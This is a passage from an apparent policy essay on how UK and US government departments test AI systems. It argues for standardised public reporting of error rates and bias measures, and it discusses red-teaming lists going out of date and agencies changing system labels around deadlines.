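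A department could withhold details that would help fraudsters or attackers and still publish the date of its last test, the version tested, the number of cases, who ran the test and the error rates for each group. The National Physical Laboratory published error rates by sex and ethnicity for software that police use to find suspects. A tool for ranking job applicants is unlikely to need more secrecy than that software.

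### Whether central guidance would be too rigid

The UK government leaves so much to departments because, CDDO argues, there is no single way to test AI. Rule-based systems, predictive models and chatbots need different approaches, in its view, so it offers its framework as a shared baseline that any department can adapt.

This is a good argument against a universal pass mark. If the government required every system to be right 95% of the time, GOV.UK Chat would fail with 90%, but a fraud model that never flagged anybody would pass, because it would get 98% of the requests in the earlier example right.

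Detailed guidance can also go out of date. A 2023 manual for testing chatbots would be little help to a team now testing an agent with access to email. The problem is worst in red teaming, because developers train their models to resist known attacks. A department that worked through an old list could find no weaknesses even if newer attacks would succeed. But the steps in testing change much more slowly than the attacks. Testers will still need to agree on which harms to look for, record what they tried, fix the weaknesses and test again.

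The argument is weak for bias checks because recall, precision and false positive rates do not depend on how a model works, and their formulas stay the same when a supplier releases a new version. The DWP took its method of comparing groups from Cabinet Office guidance published in 2020 and was still using it in 2025. This central guidance also gave outsiders figures they could analyse and dispute.

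Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the Trump administration had kept many of the US AI safeguards that the Biden administration introduced in March 2024. However, it dropped the explicit duty to compare performance between groups.

Firm rules have a different drawback, which can be seen in the United States. When strict duties depend on a label, agencies have a reason to avoid it. The Energy Department and the EPA both changed their labels around the deadline. They may have been right to, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were correcting mistakes or avoiding the duties.

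The UK could reduce this problem by standardising the reporting and letting departments decide what results are acceptable. Every department with a risk-scoring model would publish the same few error rates, with their margins of error, and GDS would review the list of measures each year. Departments would still rightly object to reporting false positive rates by age for trivial tools, such as software that sorts meeting requests. Someone outside the project should decide which tools are trivial. The inspector general did this at the SBA, but only after the Palantir contract had been running for eight months.
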